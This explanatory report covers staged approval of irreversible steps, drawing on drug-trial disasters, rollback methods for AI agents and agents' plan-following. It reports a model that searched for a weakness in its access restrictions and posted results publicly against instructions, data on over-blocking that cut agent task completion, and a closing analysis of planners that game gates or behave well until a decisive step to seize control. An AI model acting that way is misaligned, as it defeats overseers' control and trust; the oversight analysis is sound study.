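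Fisher and Hanemann use this difference to correct ordinary calculations of costs and benefits. A planner should estimate how useful future information would be after each choice and count that value in the choice's favour. If both choices close off something important, neither should be the default, and the calculation may favour either acting or waiting.

They also distinguish two planners who both respond to new evidence. One allows for future learning when making each decision, while the other updates the plan when evidence arrives but always assumes that no more will come. In the lake example, the second planner would leave the waste untreated in the first year, just like a planner who fixed everything in advance. Even with a gate after every stage, a reviewer can make this mistake by judging each proposal as if the present decision were the last.

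Waiting can also close off options, as it did at Teton Dam, where the reservoir kept rising while the engineer waited for an answer.

### Choices before an irreversible step

The planner can often reduce the risk by reordering the work. Suppose a project succeeds only if an irreversible purchase works and a test shows that the staff can use the equipment. The purchase costs 100 and works with probability 0.9, while the test costs 10 and succeeds with probability 0.6. If the team can borrow equipment for the test, it should test before buying. The expected cost is then 10 + 0.6 × 100 = 70, compared with 100 + 0.9 × 10 = 109 in the opposite order. The project has a 54% chance of success either way, but testing first limits the loss to 10 if the staff cannot use the equipment.

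A smaller commitment can also serve as a pilot. In the example with a gain of 100 or a loss of 120, suppose the planner can commit a tenth of the money first and learn from the result. This tenth is worth 1.2 on average. The planner then commits the rest only in the good case, which adds 0.6 × 90 = 54. The total is about 55, as with the perfect pilot, and the planner pays no separate fee. This works only if the small commitment behaves like the large one, so it would not suit a bridge, where building a tenth would teach the planner little about whether people will use the whole.

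A reversible step can sometimes replace an irreversible one. An agent can write an email as a draft, move files to an archive instead of deleting them, or rent equipment before buying it. If negotiating a right to cancel reduced the possible loss from 120 to 20, committing now would be worth 52 instead of 12. If no pilot is available, the planner should therefore be willing to pay up to 40 for that right.

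If no such substitute exists, the team can rehearse the step. A practice run on a copy of a database can reveal a faulty command or a missing permission before anyone deletes the original. A rehearsal is less useful for predicting how customers or competitors will react, because they don't take part in it.

The remaining option is to review a step that cannot be undone as strictly as a plan that must be approved whole. The reviewer cannot rely on a later checkpoint to catch mistakes, so the executor should be required to state exactly what will change, who will see it and which assumptions, if false, would make the step a mistake. Someone other than the planner should check those assumptions. The approval should cover only that step under the stated conditions. For example, an approval to delete one customer's records on Monday should not allow the executor to delete another customer's records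 on Friday.

Refusing every irreversible step is not a practical alternative. Kang and colleagues tested software that blocked an agent's action if the software could not find a sufficiently reliable way to reverse it. They used simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average task-completion scores rose in only eight of 18 combinations of model and business. One small Llama model improved from 0.29 to 0.47 on airline tasks, but the larger gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.46 to 0.21 on shop tasks. These scores do not measure how much harm the blocks prevented, but they suggest that a blanket refusal can stop an agent from doing what customers legitimately want.

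### Rolling back an agent's work

When a mistake or a change of mind affects finished work, Zhai and colleagues propose going back only as far as necessary, although starting again would be simpler. Suppose a user changes the dates of a trip after an agent has taken ten steps to arrange it. The first five steps were searches and the sixth booked a flight. The agent cancels the flight, reverses whatever else it did after step five and makes a new plan from there.

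The agent finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, and resumes from just before it. Zhai and colleagues prove that this minimises the combined overhead of compensation and discarded work, provided that going back further never reduces that overhead. In 1,008 runs with the model DeepSeek-V3, the method produced results about as good as those of a complete restart, which wasted 14.6 times as many steps.

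Those tests used simulated tools that came with the correct grades, so the results do not show how well the method works when a grade is wrong. The method also discards everything after the conflict. If the agent booked a restaurant at step seven and the booking still suits the new dates, the agent would cancel it anyway. The proof covers only how far back to go, and a planner that can repair single steps may do better.

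*AgentRewind* compares rollback with other responses to failure on 82 engineering tasks. An agent could carry on from its current position, restart with notes from earlier attempts, have a safety model check every action in advance, or roll back to an earlier checkpoint with a summary of what went wrong. With both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, the agent completed the most tasks when it rolled back. With GPT-5.4, checking every action did markedly worse than carrying on, which is another reason to reserve strict checks for the steps that need them.

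An agent also has to know which of its beliefs are still true after a rollback. If it found a key in a drawer and then returned to an earlier state, it should remember where the key is but not believe that it is holding it. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* describes a method that makes this distinction and returns to the latest checkpoint that is free of the conditions that caused the failure. The method raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points on three sets of long tasks.

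These methods work only on what the system controls. For example, AgentRewind restores the files in the agent's working folder, but it cannot reverse a network request, a call to an outside service or a change in another running program.

Even within a folder, restoring an earlier state can destroy someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, and then another writer changed a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy erased both changes. Another method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, and removed only the agent's edit. When the agent and the other writer had edited the same line, it left the file unchanged so that a person could decide.

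In Git, a program that records successive versions of software, an agent committed a change and a colleague then committed another. The usual command for undoing the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the history and left the agent's in place. In a database, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone else had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so a check that only compared it with its original state would have passed.

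A test of a rollback procedure should check that work other people did after the change survives. The team should also ask what people have already done because of the mistaken change. If an agent records the wrong address for a supplier and sends three payments there, correcting the address does not bring back the money.

There is still little research on these problems. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to AI agents that keep information from one task to the next. It finds much more work on storing and retrieving this information than on controlling or recovering it, and calls rollback "the rarest capability".

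### A result that others had already used

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a mistake that the company could withdraw but not undo. During an internal test, one of its models worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model found a better way to lower the learning rate over time, which controls the size of each adjustment during training.

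OpenAI had told the model to report its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the contest's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a public website for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the restrictions that blocked its outside access, found one and posted the result on GitHub.

OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it. Six successive record-setting entries cited the model's submission and together reduced the number of training steps from 3,030 to 2,890. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 produced one of these entries when another company, Prime Intellect, tested it on the same contest. Claude had read the submission and used the discovery.

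The disclosure seems to have done little harm, and the other participants benefited from it. But the same sequence of events could have exposed a customer's data or a serious security flaw. Nobody had submitted the GitHub post for approval, so a strict review of the plan's irreversible steps would have missed it. Preventing it required a barrier that the model could not get around.

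## Harm that shows only after later stages have begun

OpenAI soon noticed its model's post. Other harms take weeks or years to show, and by then the executor may have begun several more stages.

Suppose a water company is fitting a new type of pipe that always starts to leak after five weeks. The company fits it in one house in the first week, two in the second, four in the third, and so on. By the time the first house leaks, the company will have fitted the pipe in 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 houses. If it had waited five weeks after each stage, it would have fitted the pipe in only one house before discovering the leak.

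In general, let d be the detection delay and s the time between the start of one stage and the start of the next. The company begins n = d/s stages, rounded up, before it sees the first leak. If each stage is g times as large as the one before, the number of houses by then is

1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹ = (gⁿ − 1)/(g − 1)

| Delay divided by stage length | Stages of equal size | Each stage 50% larger | Each stage twice as large |
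|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 31 |
| 10 | 10 | 113 | 1,023 |

If only some pipes are faulty, the first leak may come from a later stage. If it comes from the fourth stage, a company that waits will have fitted 15 houses, while one that starts a stage every week will have fitted 255.

Just before the first leak, the weekly schedule also looks deceptively good. The company has 31 dry houses, but they provide no evidence about the failure rate because none of the pipes has been in place long enough to leak. If the company counted the houses as 31 successful trials, it would have no basis for concluding that the failure rate was probably below about 9%.

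### The Rennes trial

In July 2015 the French company Biotrial began giving a new drug, BIA 10-2474, to healthy volunteers in Rennes. The Portuguese company Bial had developed it, initially to treat nerve pain. The drug blocks FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, which acts on some of the same brain receptors as cannabis.

The French medicines regulator gives the dates and doses in ANSM's *Chronology of the evaluation and performance of the clinical trial* (2016). Biotrial first gave single doses to groups of eight, in which six people received the drug and two a placebo. These doses rose in eight steps from 0.25 to 100 mg. Further groups of eight took a dose every day, for a planned ten days:

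| Daily dose | Dates | Total per person |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 mg | 6–15 October 2015 | 25 mg |
| 5 mg | 28 October–6 November | 50 mg |
| 10 mg | 17–26 November | 100 mg |
| 20 mg | 9–18 December | 200 mg |
| 50 mg | 6–11 January 2016 (halted) | 250–300 mg |

The regulator had received no reports of serious harm from Biotrial before the 50 mg group started. On 10 January, the group's fifth day, one volunteer fell ill and went to hospital that evening. At about 8 the next morning, staff gave the other seven their sixth dose without waiting for the results of his brain scan. He was in a coma by late morning, and Bial and Biotrial halted the trial that day. He died on 17 January.

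The other five who had taken the drug also went to hospital. ANSM's documents give conflicting dates, but Bird, Bailey and colleagues write in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474* that two went on 11 January, two on the 12th, and the last on the 13th as a precaution. Two of the five became seriously ill and still had symptoms, mainly affecting coordination and memory, when they left hospital. Two had mild or unclear symptoms, and one had no specific complaint, according to ANSM's *Report by the Temporary Specialist Scientific Committee* (2016), which outside experts wrote.

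### Delay and failure to pause

All six people on the drug had started on the same day, and the harm took five days to show, so each had taken five doses before anyone knew of a problem. Even if staff had stopped dosing that evening, the other five would already have taken 250 mg, as much as the man who died.

Because staff did not pause dosing, some volunteers received a sixth dose. Nobody knows how much it worsened the injuries. The man who died had taken five doses and everyone who took six survived, so the sixth dose cannot explain the death. But staff could easily have avoided giving it, since the volunteers were living at the centre and a day's pause would have caused little disruption. According to correspondence that Bird and colleagues cite, the duty doctor who sent the first man to hospital had asked whether the drug might be responsible.

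Starting one volunteer ahead of the others could have limited the damage, but only with a long enough gap. Biotrial had used a 24-hour gap in the first single-dose group. With the same gap in the 50 mg group, the others would have taken four doses by the time the first volunteer fell ill. With a five-day gap they would have taken none, provided the first volunteer was one of those the drug made visibly ill.

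Laboratory results were late as well. ANSM's experts found that when Biotrial moved to 50 mg, its latest measurements of the drug in volunteers' blood came from the 10 mg group. Exposure to the drug rose faster than the dose from 20 mg upwards, but that result came too late to influence the decision.

Single doses could mislead because a drug taken daily can build up in the body. If a fraction r of the drug remains after a day, a daily dose D builds up towards D/(1 − r). After single doses of 100 mg, the body took about 10 hours on average to remove half the drug, so r would be about 0.19. With a daily dose of 50 mg, the amount in the body would then level off at about 62 mg, well below the 100 mg that volunteers had tolerated. But if the body took two days to remove half, the amount would level off at about 171 mg. The experts concluded that some of the 50 mg group must have taken longer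 than 10 hours to remove half the drug, because their blood levels were still rising slowly at the fifth and sixth doses.

The reviewers also had a reason to stop raising the dose much earlier. The experts calculated from animal studies that blocking the enzyme completely would take 10 to 40 mg, but 5 mg was almost enough in people. They therefore called the planned maximum of 100 mg "absolutely excessive" and thought Biotrial should have revised its plan as results came in.

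The stopping rules were too weak to make up for this. Bird and colleagues found that the protocol advised against a higher dose if four people in a group had the same severe reaction to the drug. For abnormal laboratory results, heart traces or vital signs, the threshold was six people, which was everyone in the group who received the drug.

### Disputed explanations

ANSM's experts thought the drug had probably built up in the brain and damaged something other than its intended target. They could not determine whether it had blocked related enzymes or whether a fragment of it had attached to brain proteins. Blocking FAAH was an unlikely cause, because other drugs that block it had caused no such injuries. American and European regulators also concluded that the harm was specific to this drug, according to *Targeting the Endocannabinoid System in the Treatment of Posttraumatic Stress Disorder*.

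It is less clear whether there had been warnings. The experts saw nothing in the animal studies that should have prevented a human trial, because the deaths and nerve damage occurred at very high doses. But *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*, a later review, notes that animals showed weakness and poor coordination at doses below the toxic ones.

Two volunteers in the 10 mg group also had brief vision problems, which the trial's safety committee judged unrelated to the drug. The experts called this blurred vision in their final report, but Bird and colleagues point out that an earlier version had "double vision", which was also one of the first symptoms of the man who died. Bird and colleagues also cite a *Le Figaro* report that a later scan showed one of the two had had a stroke, possibly around the time of the trial. In scans from earlier groups,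 the experts reported no abnormalities that the drug was likely to have caused.

### How European guidance changed

Europe already had a guideline on first-in-human trials because of an earlier accident in London in 2006. Researchers gave healthy volunteers an antibody called TGN1412 ten minutes apart, which left almost no time to see how one had reacted before treating the next. All six who received it became dangerously ill.

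The regulators revised the guideline after Rennes, according to *The Association for Human Pharmacology in the Pharmaceutical Industry London Meeting 2018*. The new version, European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks for first-in-human and early* (2017), took effect in February 2018. Its main changes bear directly on what went wrong:

- One person receives the drug before the rest of the group, in repeated-dose groups as well as single-dose ones.
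- Nobody starts the next group until reviewers have seen the data from the group immediately before it. They also look again at all earlier groups, in case harm has appeared since the last decision.
- The protocol sets a maximum exposure. For healthy volunteers, this should generally stay within the range in which the drug is expected to have its intended effect.
- Dose increases become smaller if exposure starts to rise faster than the dose.
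- Stopping rules are unambiguous and end dosing immediately.

Under the guideline, researchers can make exceptions if they justify them, and a reduced set of blood measurements may sometimes be enough. The requirement to treat one person first would have helped little in Rennes if that person had been only one dose ahead of the others. The limit on exposure would probably have made more difference, because it does not depend on noticing the harm in time.

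### Fialuridine

The Rennes trial showed little sign of harm or benefit before the first volunteer fell ill. In the 1993 trial of fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, the early results looked like a success.

Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) planned to treat 15 patients for 24 weeks. In an earlier trial, four weeks of treatment had suppressed the virus, but usually only temporarily. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), the amount of virus in the patients' blood fell steeply during the first eight weeks of the new trial, and their side effects were fairly mild.

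Side effects worsened after the ninth week. On 25 June one patient's liver failed, although he had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier. The researchers halted the trial the next day and told everyone to stop taking the drug, but six more patients became severely ill in the following weeks. Five of the seven died, and the other two needed liver transplants. Five other participants were probably saved by starting later. They had taken the drug for less than four weeks and showed no sign of poisoning, according to Peltz and Glenn in *Fialuridine Induces Acute Liver Failure in Chimeric TK-NOG Mice*.

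The researchers had misread an important warning sign in earlier trials. A rise in liver enzymes in the blood usually indicates liver damage, but in hepatitis B it can also occur when the immune system clears infected cells, so the researchers took it as evidence that the treatment was working. In the fatal trial, the enzymes hardly changed as the patients' livers failed. Doctors who relied on this measure could have mistaken damage for success and then missed more serious damage.

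Earlier patients had also become ill long after treatment. One man in the four-week trial died four months after his last dose. His doctors suspected the drug but could not establish the cause, because he had since had gallbladder surgery. The Institute of Medicine later identified him as the first clear victim. Another patient first felt numbness and tingling five months after his last dose. The researchers knew about the death when they started the longer trial and told the new patients about it. Remembering it helped the researchers recognise the cause quickly in June, but by then most patients had taken the drug for more than two months.

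Investigators disagreed about whether anyone was to blame. The Institute of Medicine found no negligence, and an NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident". But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) formally warned the researchers and companies that they had broken rules on reporting and procedure, according to BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994). An FDA task force wanted researchers to assume that the drug had caused every adverse event, but the Institute of Medicine rejected this assumption because it ignores other evidence. The Institute calculated that comparing deaths with the expected number and following patients for six months would probably not have prevented the trial.

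### Longer holds and limits on outstanding results

The simplest remedy is to wait for the complete results of one stage before starting the next. In the pipe example, the company would reach its fifth stage after 20 weeks instead of four. Suppose each week of delay costs £1,000 and each leaking house costs £10,000. Waiting costs £16,000 if the pipes are sound and saves £300,000 if they are bad. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of bad pipes is more than about 5%.

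A hold can also stop work that was safe. After the death in Rennes, the FDA suspended all trials of drugs that block the same enzyme. A trial of one such drug for social anxiety was on hold from January to December 2016, according to *The effects of inhibition of fatty acid amide hydrolase (FAAH) by JNJ-42165279*. Regulators needed that time to find out whether the other drugs posed the same danger, and found that they did not.

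Another option is to keep working but limit the number of houses whose results aren't yet known. The company could allow no more than ten houses at a time to have pipes less than five weeks old. It could then fit pipes in two houses a week, and at most ten houses would be at risk when the first leak appeared.

A fixed limit slows a large programme, so the reviewer can raise it as good results arrive. One rule is that the number of houses waiting for results must not exceed the number that have gone five weeks without a leak. The total then doubles every five weeks instead of every week. By the 3/n rule used for software releases, the expected number of leaks in the waiting houses is unlikely to be more than about three.

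### Early indicators

The company might not have to wait five weeks if a sensor could detect a weakening pipe after one week. Suppose the sensor detects 80% of bad pipes and misses the others at random. If all the pipes are bad, the company will have fitted an average of about 1.4 houses by the sensor's first warning, even on the weekly schedule.

If the sensor instead misses 20% of designs entirely, because it cannot detect how they fail, the average is 7 houses. The company has a one-in-five chance of learning nothing before the 31 houses start to leak. False alarms matter too. If the sensor wrongly rejects 5% of sound pipes, it has an 80% chance of rejecting at least one of 31.

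To validate an indicator, the reviewer needs past cases in which both the early measurement and the eventual outcome are known. These cases show how often the indicator missed harm or gave a false alarm. The reviewer then chooses a threshold and tests it on new cases, preferably including different kinds of failure.

An indicator that predicts an outcome well can still be a poor way to judge a treatment. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict sudden death, so doctors used to give patients drugs to suppress them. In *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) reported a trial of two of these drugs in patients whose irregular heartbeats the drugs had reduced. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. Researchers therefore also need evidence from earlier trials that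 improving the indicator with treatment improves the outcome.

Researchers in the fialuridine trials needed a way to tell whether a rise in liver enzymes was a good or bad sign. The Institute of Medicine recommended that researchers write down beforehand how they would distinguish a drug's effects from changes in the disease. It also recommended comparison groups and independent safety monitors, though it warned that small trials miss most side effects.

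### Using incomplete results

Waiting for complete results can waste information, since ten weeks without harm in a twelve-week observation period is already some evidence that a treatment is safe for that patient. In *Sequential Designs for Phase I Clinical Trials with Late-Onset Toxicities*, Cheung and Chappell (2000) proposed the time-to-event continual reassessment method (TITE-CRM), which uses these partial results.

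The original continual reassessment method assumes a curve that relates dose to the risk of serious side effects. After each result, a computer updates the curve and recommends the dose whose estimated risk is closest to a chosen target. A later version, TITE-CRM, gives partial weight to patients who are still under observation. If a dose has risk p, a patient who has completed the observation period without harm contributes 1 − p to the calculation, and one who has been well for a fraction w of the period contributes 1 − wp.

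Suppose twelve patients have taken the same dose and none has come to harm. Four have completed the period, four are halfway through it and four have completed a quarter. These are the highest risks reasonably compatible with the results, by the 5% standard used earlier:

| How researchers count the patients | Upper limit for the risk |
|---|---|
| All twelve as complete | 22% |
| With partial weights | 36% |
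| Only the four complete results | 53% |

The simplest weights assume that harm is equally likely at any time in the period. That assumption would have been dangerous for fialuridine. A patient who had completed eight of the 24 weeks would have received a weight of one-third. If the true risk was 70%, the method would have put the chance of ten such patients all being well at only 7%. Their good health would therefore have counted as strong evidence that the drug was safer, even though it was weak evidence about harm that began after the ninth week. Cheung and Chappell's method allows other weights, but researchers have to know roughly when harm is likely to appear.

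Delayed results also cause problems for statistical rules on stopping a trial early. Ordinary group sequential rules, which set a stricter standard for repeated looks at the data, work best when each result arrives quickly. If a trial recruits four patients a week and measures each patient's outcome ten weeks after they join, 40 patients will have results outstanding at each look. Those results will arrive after the researchers stop recruiting, and may support the opposite conclusion.

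Hampson and Jennison (2013), in *Group Sequential Tests for Delayed Responses*, deal with this by splitting the decision in two. At each look at the data, researchers use one threshold to decide whether to stop recruiting. If they stop, they wait for the outstanding results and then use a second threshold to decide whether the treatment works. They choose both thresholds together to control the overall chance of a false alarm.

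Hampson and Jennison show that the longer a trial's outcomes take to observe, the less stopping early reduces the number of patients it needs. Researchers can recover some of that reduction by also using an early measurement that correlates with the final outcome, while still basing their conclusion on the final outcome. A gate reviewer can likewise decide in two steps, first holding all new stages and then, once the outstanding results are in, deciding whether to go back.

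### Acting again too soon

Delay can also lead people to overcorrect. Suppose a doctor wants to lower a patient's blood pressure by 20 points with tablets that each lower it by 5, but only after four weeks. If she adds one tablet to the daily dose every week until she sees the full 20-point fall, she will see it seven weeks after the first tablet. By then the patient will be on seven tablets, and his blood pressure will eventually fall by a total of 35 points. To avoid this, she needs to count the expected effect of the tablets that have not yet started to work.

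Sterman (1989) measured this mistake in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, using a board game about selling beer. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Each week they fill the orders they receive and order more beer from the next player in the chain, except the brewery, which decides how much to make. Deliveries take several weeks. Each case in stock costs a player $0.50 a week, and each case owed to a customer costs $1 a week. The retailer's customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight from the fifth week on. Only the retailer sees what they buy, and the players may not discuss it.

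In the 11 games that Sterman analysed, teams' costs averaged $2,028. A simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings would have reduced that to $204. Customers' orders rose by only four cases, but retailers' weekly orders peaked at an average of 15 cases and breweries' at 32.

Sterman found that a formula described most players' orders fairly well:

order = expected demand + α(S* − S − βL)

S is the player's stock, S* is the desired level, and L is the beer ordered but not yet received. The number α is the share of the shortage the player tries to make up each week, and β is the share of undelivered beer the player takes into account. A player who takes all of it into account has a β of 1, but the average was 0.34. Players therefore ordered again to fix shortages that earlier orders would have fixed. When the beer arrived, they had far too much, and many blamed their customers for erratic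 demand.

The players had little experience of the game and little at stake, so a professional buyer with good records might do better. A project team can keep such records for its corrections. Each entry needs the action, its expected effect and the date by which that effect should be visible. Until then, the team should count the correction as pending unless new evidence shows that it has failed. An emergency stop should still take place as soon as someone suspects serious harm.

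### When no wait is long enough

Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, typically appears 20 to 50 years after someone breathes in the asbestos that causes it. No builder could test a new material in one house and wait that long before using it in another. When harm takes longer to appear than the next stage can be delayed, good early results are weak evidence that a step is safe, and the reviewer has to judge it largely in advance.

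The evidence then has to come from knowledge of how the step could cause harm, experience with similar cases, and tests on a stand-in. For drugs that may alter DNA, the Institute of Medicine recommended treating at least two animal species for as long as the planned human trial, then continuing to observe some of the animals. Such tests can still miss the harm if the stand-in lacks the relevant weakness. The drug fialuridine damages mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, and there is some evidence that it enters human mitochondria through a protein that mouse mitochondria lack. Peltz and Glenn later showed that tests on mice with human liver cells could reveal the danger.

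A reviewer who approves the step anyway can limit how many people it affects and prepare for harm that appears later. For a new building material, that might mean using it only where workers can later remove it, keeping a list of every building that contains it, and setting aside money for its removal.

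## Staged approval when AI systems write and execute the plan

TSB's IT function agreed to drop the second data centre from the load tests without documenting the decision or escalating it. An AI agent can depart from an approved stage in the same way, and it may also write the only report of what it did. Somebody therefore has to check whether the agent carried out the approved stage before a reviewer asks whether that stage worked.

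### Whether agents follow the plan

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' plans with their later actions. Three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B) did simulated household chores, browsed the web and repaired software. Each model wrote a plan for a task, then received the plan as text and chose its actions one at a time. A program checked whether the actions completed every step it could assess, in the planned order. Extra actions between steps did not count against the agent.

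These are the shares of runs that kept to the plan, from the lowest to the highest of the three models:

| Tasks | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of more than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores (ALFWorld) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0% |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 4–11% |
| Web browsing (WebArena) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 5–33% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 0–4% |

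Some of the figures for long plans come from only a few runs. Part of the decline also occurs because longer plans give an agent more chances to deviate. An agent that carried out each step as planned 90% of the time would keep to 59% of five-step plans but only 31% of eleven-step plans. Self-conditioning, the tendency of some models to make more mistakes after seeing their own, may add to the decline. The check was also strict, because an agent failed it by skipping a step that had turned out to be unnecessary.

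Oota and colleagues then used software to impose the plan's structure, for example by dividing a task into subgoals and giving each to a separate worker. This raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on household chores and from 36% to 44% on software repair. The best method for the chores tried several plans and kept the most promising result, so extra attempts may explain part of the gain on chores. Trying several plans in this way is unsafe when a stage contains an irreversible step.

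Agents also depart from plans that people give them. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs in which four models repaired software under eight versions of their instructions. The standard plan was to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the fault, change the code, and test the change. Devstral-small went through these phases in order but added a lot of other work. GPT-5 mini often skipped the reproduction test on easier problems. DeepSeek-V3 added almost no extra work but often left out phases or changed their order, and DeepSeek-R1 followed the plan least.

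Liu and colleagues score a run on how many of the planned phases it includes, how many are in the right order, and how well it avoids activities outside the plan. They multiply the three scores and take the cube root. An agent that finds the code, changes it and submits the result without any tests gets 0.5, 0.5 and 1, for an overall score of about 0.63. This agent has skipped both phases that would have produced evidence for a reviewer, yet its score suggests moderate compliance. A gate should therefore check the essential steps one by one.

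Repeating the plan to the agent every five steps improved success across the models, but an incomplete plan could do more harm than no plan. Some departures from the plan were sensible. For example, Devstral-small tended to write the reproduction test before changing the code, even when the instructions put the test afterward. Compliance with the plan was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of problems that the models were less likely to have seen in training. The models were fairly old by late 2026, so newer ones may do better.

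An agent can also match a plan without being guided by it. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents pairs of plans that differed only in which of two pieces of information to look up first. On retail customer-service tasks, the model GPT-5.6 Luna looked up item A first 85% of the time with no plan, 91% when the plan put A first, and only 0.3% when the plan put B first. The last result shows that the plan did control the model's choice, although it seemed to make little difference when it put A first.

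A reviewer can run the same kind of test by changing a harmless detail, such as the order in which an agent checks two clinics, and seeing whether the agent complies. But agents may follow one clear priority far more reliably than a long plan. An agent can also follow its plan and still fail. Over complete tasks, giving an agent one of these plans changed its success rate by anywhere from −19.4 to +8.3 percentage points.

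When an agent departs from an approved stage, the reviewer has to decide what the result is evidence for. Suppose an agent moves Northside's bookings but skips an approved comparison of the copied records with the originals, and the clinic still has few errors. This is some evidence that the copying works but no evidence about the comparison, which the reviewer may have been relying on to catch faults at larger clinics.

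### Reports built from recorded evidence

A reviewer who reads only the agent's summary may never learn about such a departure. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose a report that starts from the record of the run. Their software sorts the record into groups that show what the user asked for, what the agent did and how it replied, and links each item to its place in the original record. The sorting uses no language model, so it cannot invent an action. A monitor model then reads the groups and picks out decisions that the user should check, with the evidence for each.

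To test monitors, Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to software that contradicted its documentation but still passed its existing tests. In one example, a program that had counted only exact matches as correct began to accept answers with a similar meaning. An approval gate that relied on the existing tests would have let through all 500 changes.

They also used 100 real coding sessions, cut off just before the user gave feedback on the agent's work. Seven of eight monitor models were better at identifying the decision in question when they had the organised evidence, but the best score rose only from 0.513 to 0.518 out of 1. Weaker monitors gained more, and even the best often failed to identify the decision fully.

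A good record of an agent's actions does not replace observing their outcomes. The record might show that the agent sent 1,500 appointment confirmations, but only the records office can confirm whether the appointments were right. The agent also must not be able to edit this record.

### Plan approval at a particle accelerator

The Advanced Light Source in California is a particle accelerator that supplies X-rays and ultraviolet light to more than 40 experimental stations. Its control room uses Osprey, software that turns an operator's request into a plan and carries it out. In *Osprey*, Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal (2025) describe a request to look up how far certain magnet devices had moved over three days, then move each one through that range and back while measuring the beam's size.

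Osprey writes the complete plan before it uses any tools and lists what each step needs and produces. In planning mode, the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Analyses that only read data can run without further approval, but a person must approve every step that controls the machine. The software also enforces operating limits and runs the code in an isolated environment.

The separate approval for machine control matters because the plan does not contain everything the agent will do. When the operator approves the plan for the beam measurement, the script that moves the magnets does not exist yet, because its settings depend on data that an earlier step will retrieve. If the operator approved only the plan, the agent would run the script without the operator having seen it.

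Osprey can pause for approval and resume later, so an organisation could use it to build gates. But Hellert and colleagues do not describe comparing results with predictions before the next step. They report a successful measurement that would normally take an expert several hours to prepare and complete. They give no figures for how often operators reject a plan or approve a faulty one.

### Why good early stages might justify later ones

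Suppose an agent has written a ten-stage plan, and the first five stages have passed their gates. The argument for approving the sixth has four premises:

1. The agent carried out the stages that the reviewer approved.
2. The gate's measurements reflect what the reviewer cares about.
3. Whatever produced the good results will also be at work in the next stage.
4. If the next stage goes wrong, people will notice in time to recover.

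The strength of the argument depends on the planner. An honest but fallible planner tries to do what the reviewer wants and reports the problems it finds. With this planner, the argument's weak point is the assumption that the causes of success in earlier stages will carry over to the next. The next stage may need abilities that the earlier ones did not test, for example when the plan moves from a clinic with few repeat bookings to one with many. Staged review suits this planner well, because many of its mistakes will show up at a gate and it will help repair them.

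A gate-optimiser does whatever gets it through the gate. At Northside, the records office counts errors for ten working days, so this planner might leave the difficult repeat bookings in a queue until the eleventh. The count would be accurate but would no longer reflect what the reviewer cares about. Passing more gates like this one would not help, because the planner could use the same trick each time.

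A waiting planner does the approved work well until it reaches a decisive step, such as gaining control of every clinic's records, and then acts against the reviewer. The measurements from earlier stages are sound, but the planner behaved well only because the decisive step was still ahead, so those results don't predict what it will do once it gets there. People may also be unable to recover, because the planner has waited for a step after which they can't stop it.

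Gate results may reveal little about which kind of planner the reviewer is dealing with. Suppose, for example, that the reviewer starts out 80% confident that the planner is honest, and gives a 10% chance each to its being a waiting planner or a gate-optimiser. Honest and waiting planners pass each gate 90% of the time, and gate-optimisers pass 99% of the time. The reviewer also has some hidden checks of things the planner does not expect anyone to measure. Gate-optimisers pass these only 30% of the time, and the other two pass 90% of the time.

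| Evidence so far | Honest | Gate-optimiser | Waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Five gates passed | 75% | 15% | 9% |
| Two hidden checks passed as well | 87% | 2% | 11% |

Passing five gates makes the reviewer slightly less confident that the planner is honest, because gate-optimisers pass most often. The five passes still help rule out an incompetent planner, and the hidden checks nearly rule out a gate-optimiser. But an honest planner remains exactly eight times as likely as a waiting one throughout, because the two have behaved identically.

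To find the limits of an honest planner, the reviewer can give it practice tasks as hard as the later stages and see whether its predictions come true. To detect a planner that optimises for passing the gate, the reviewer can also plant a fault that the gate would not catch and see whether the planner reports it.

A planner that is waiting until the decisive step to misbehave can produce good results up to that point, so those results cannot expose it. The reviewer needs evidence about how the planner makes decisions, such as its recorded reasoning, its training history or its behaviour in a realistic rehearsal of the decisive step. This evidence can mislead too, because a capable planner might leave its intentions out of its recorded reasoning or recognise the rehearsal. It is safer to have someone else check the decisive step in advance, or to have a different system carry it out, as in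 Drexler's open agency model, than to rely on the planner's good record.

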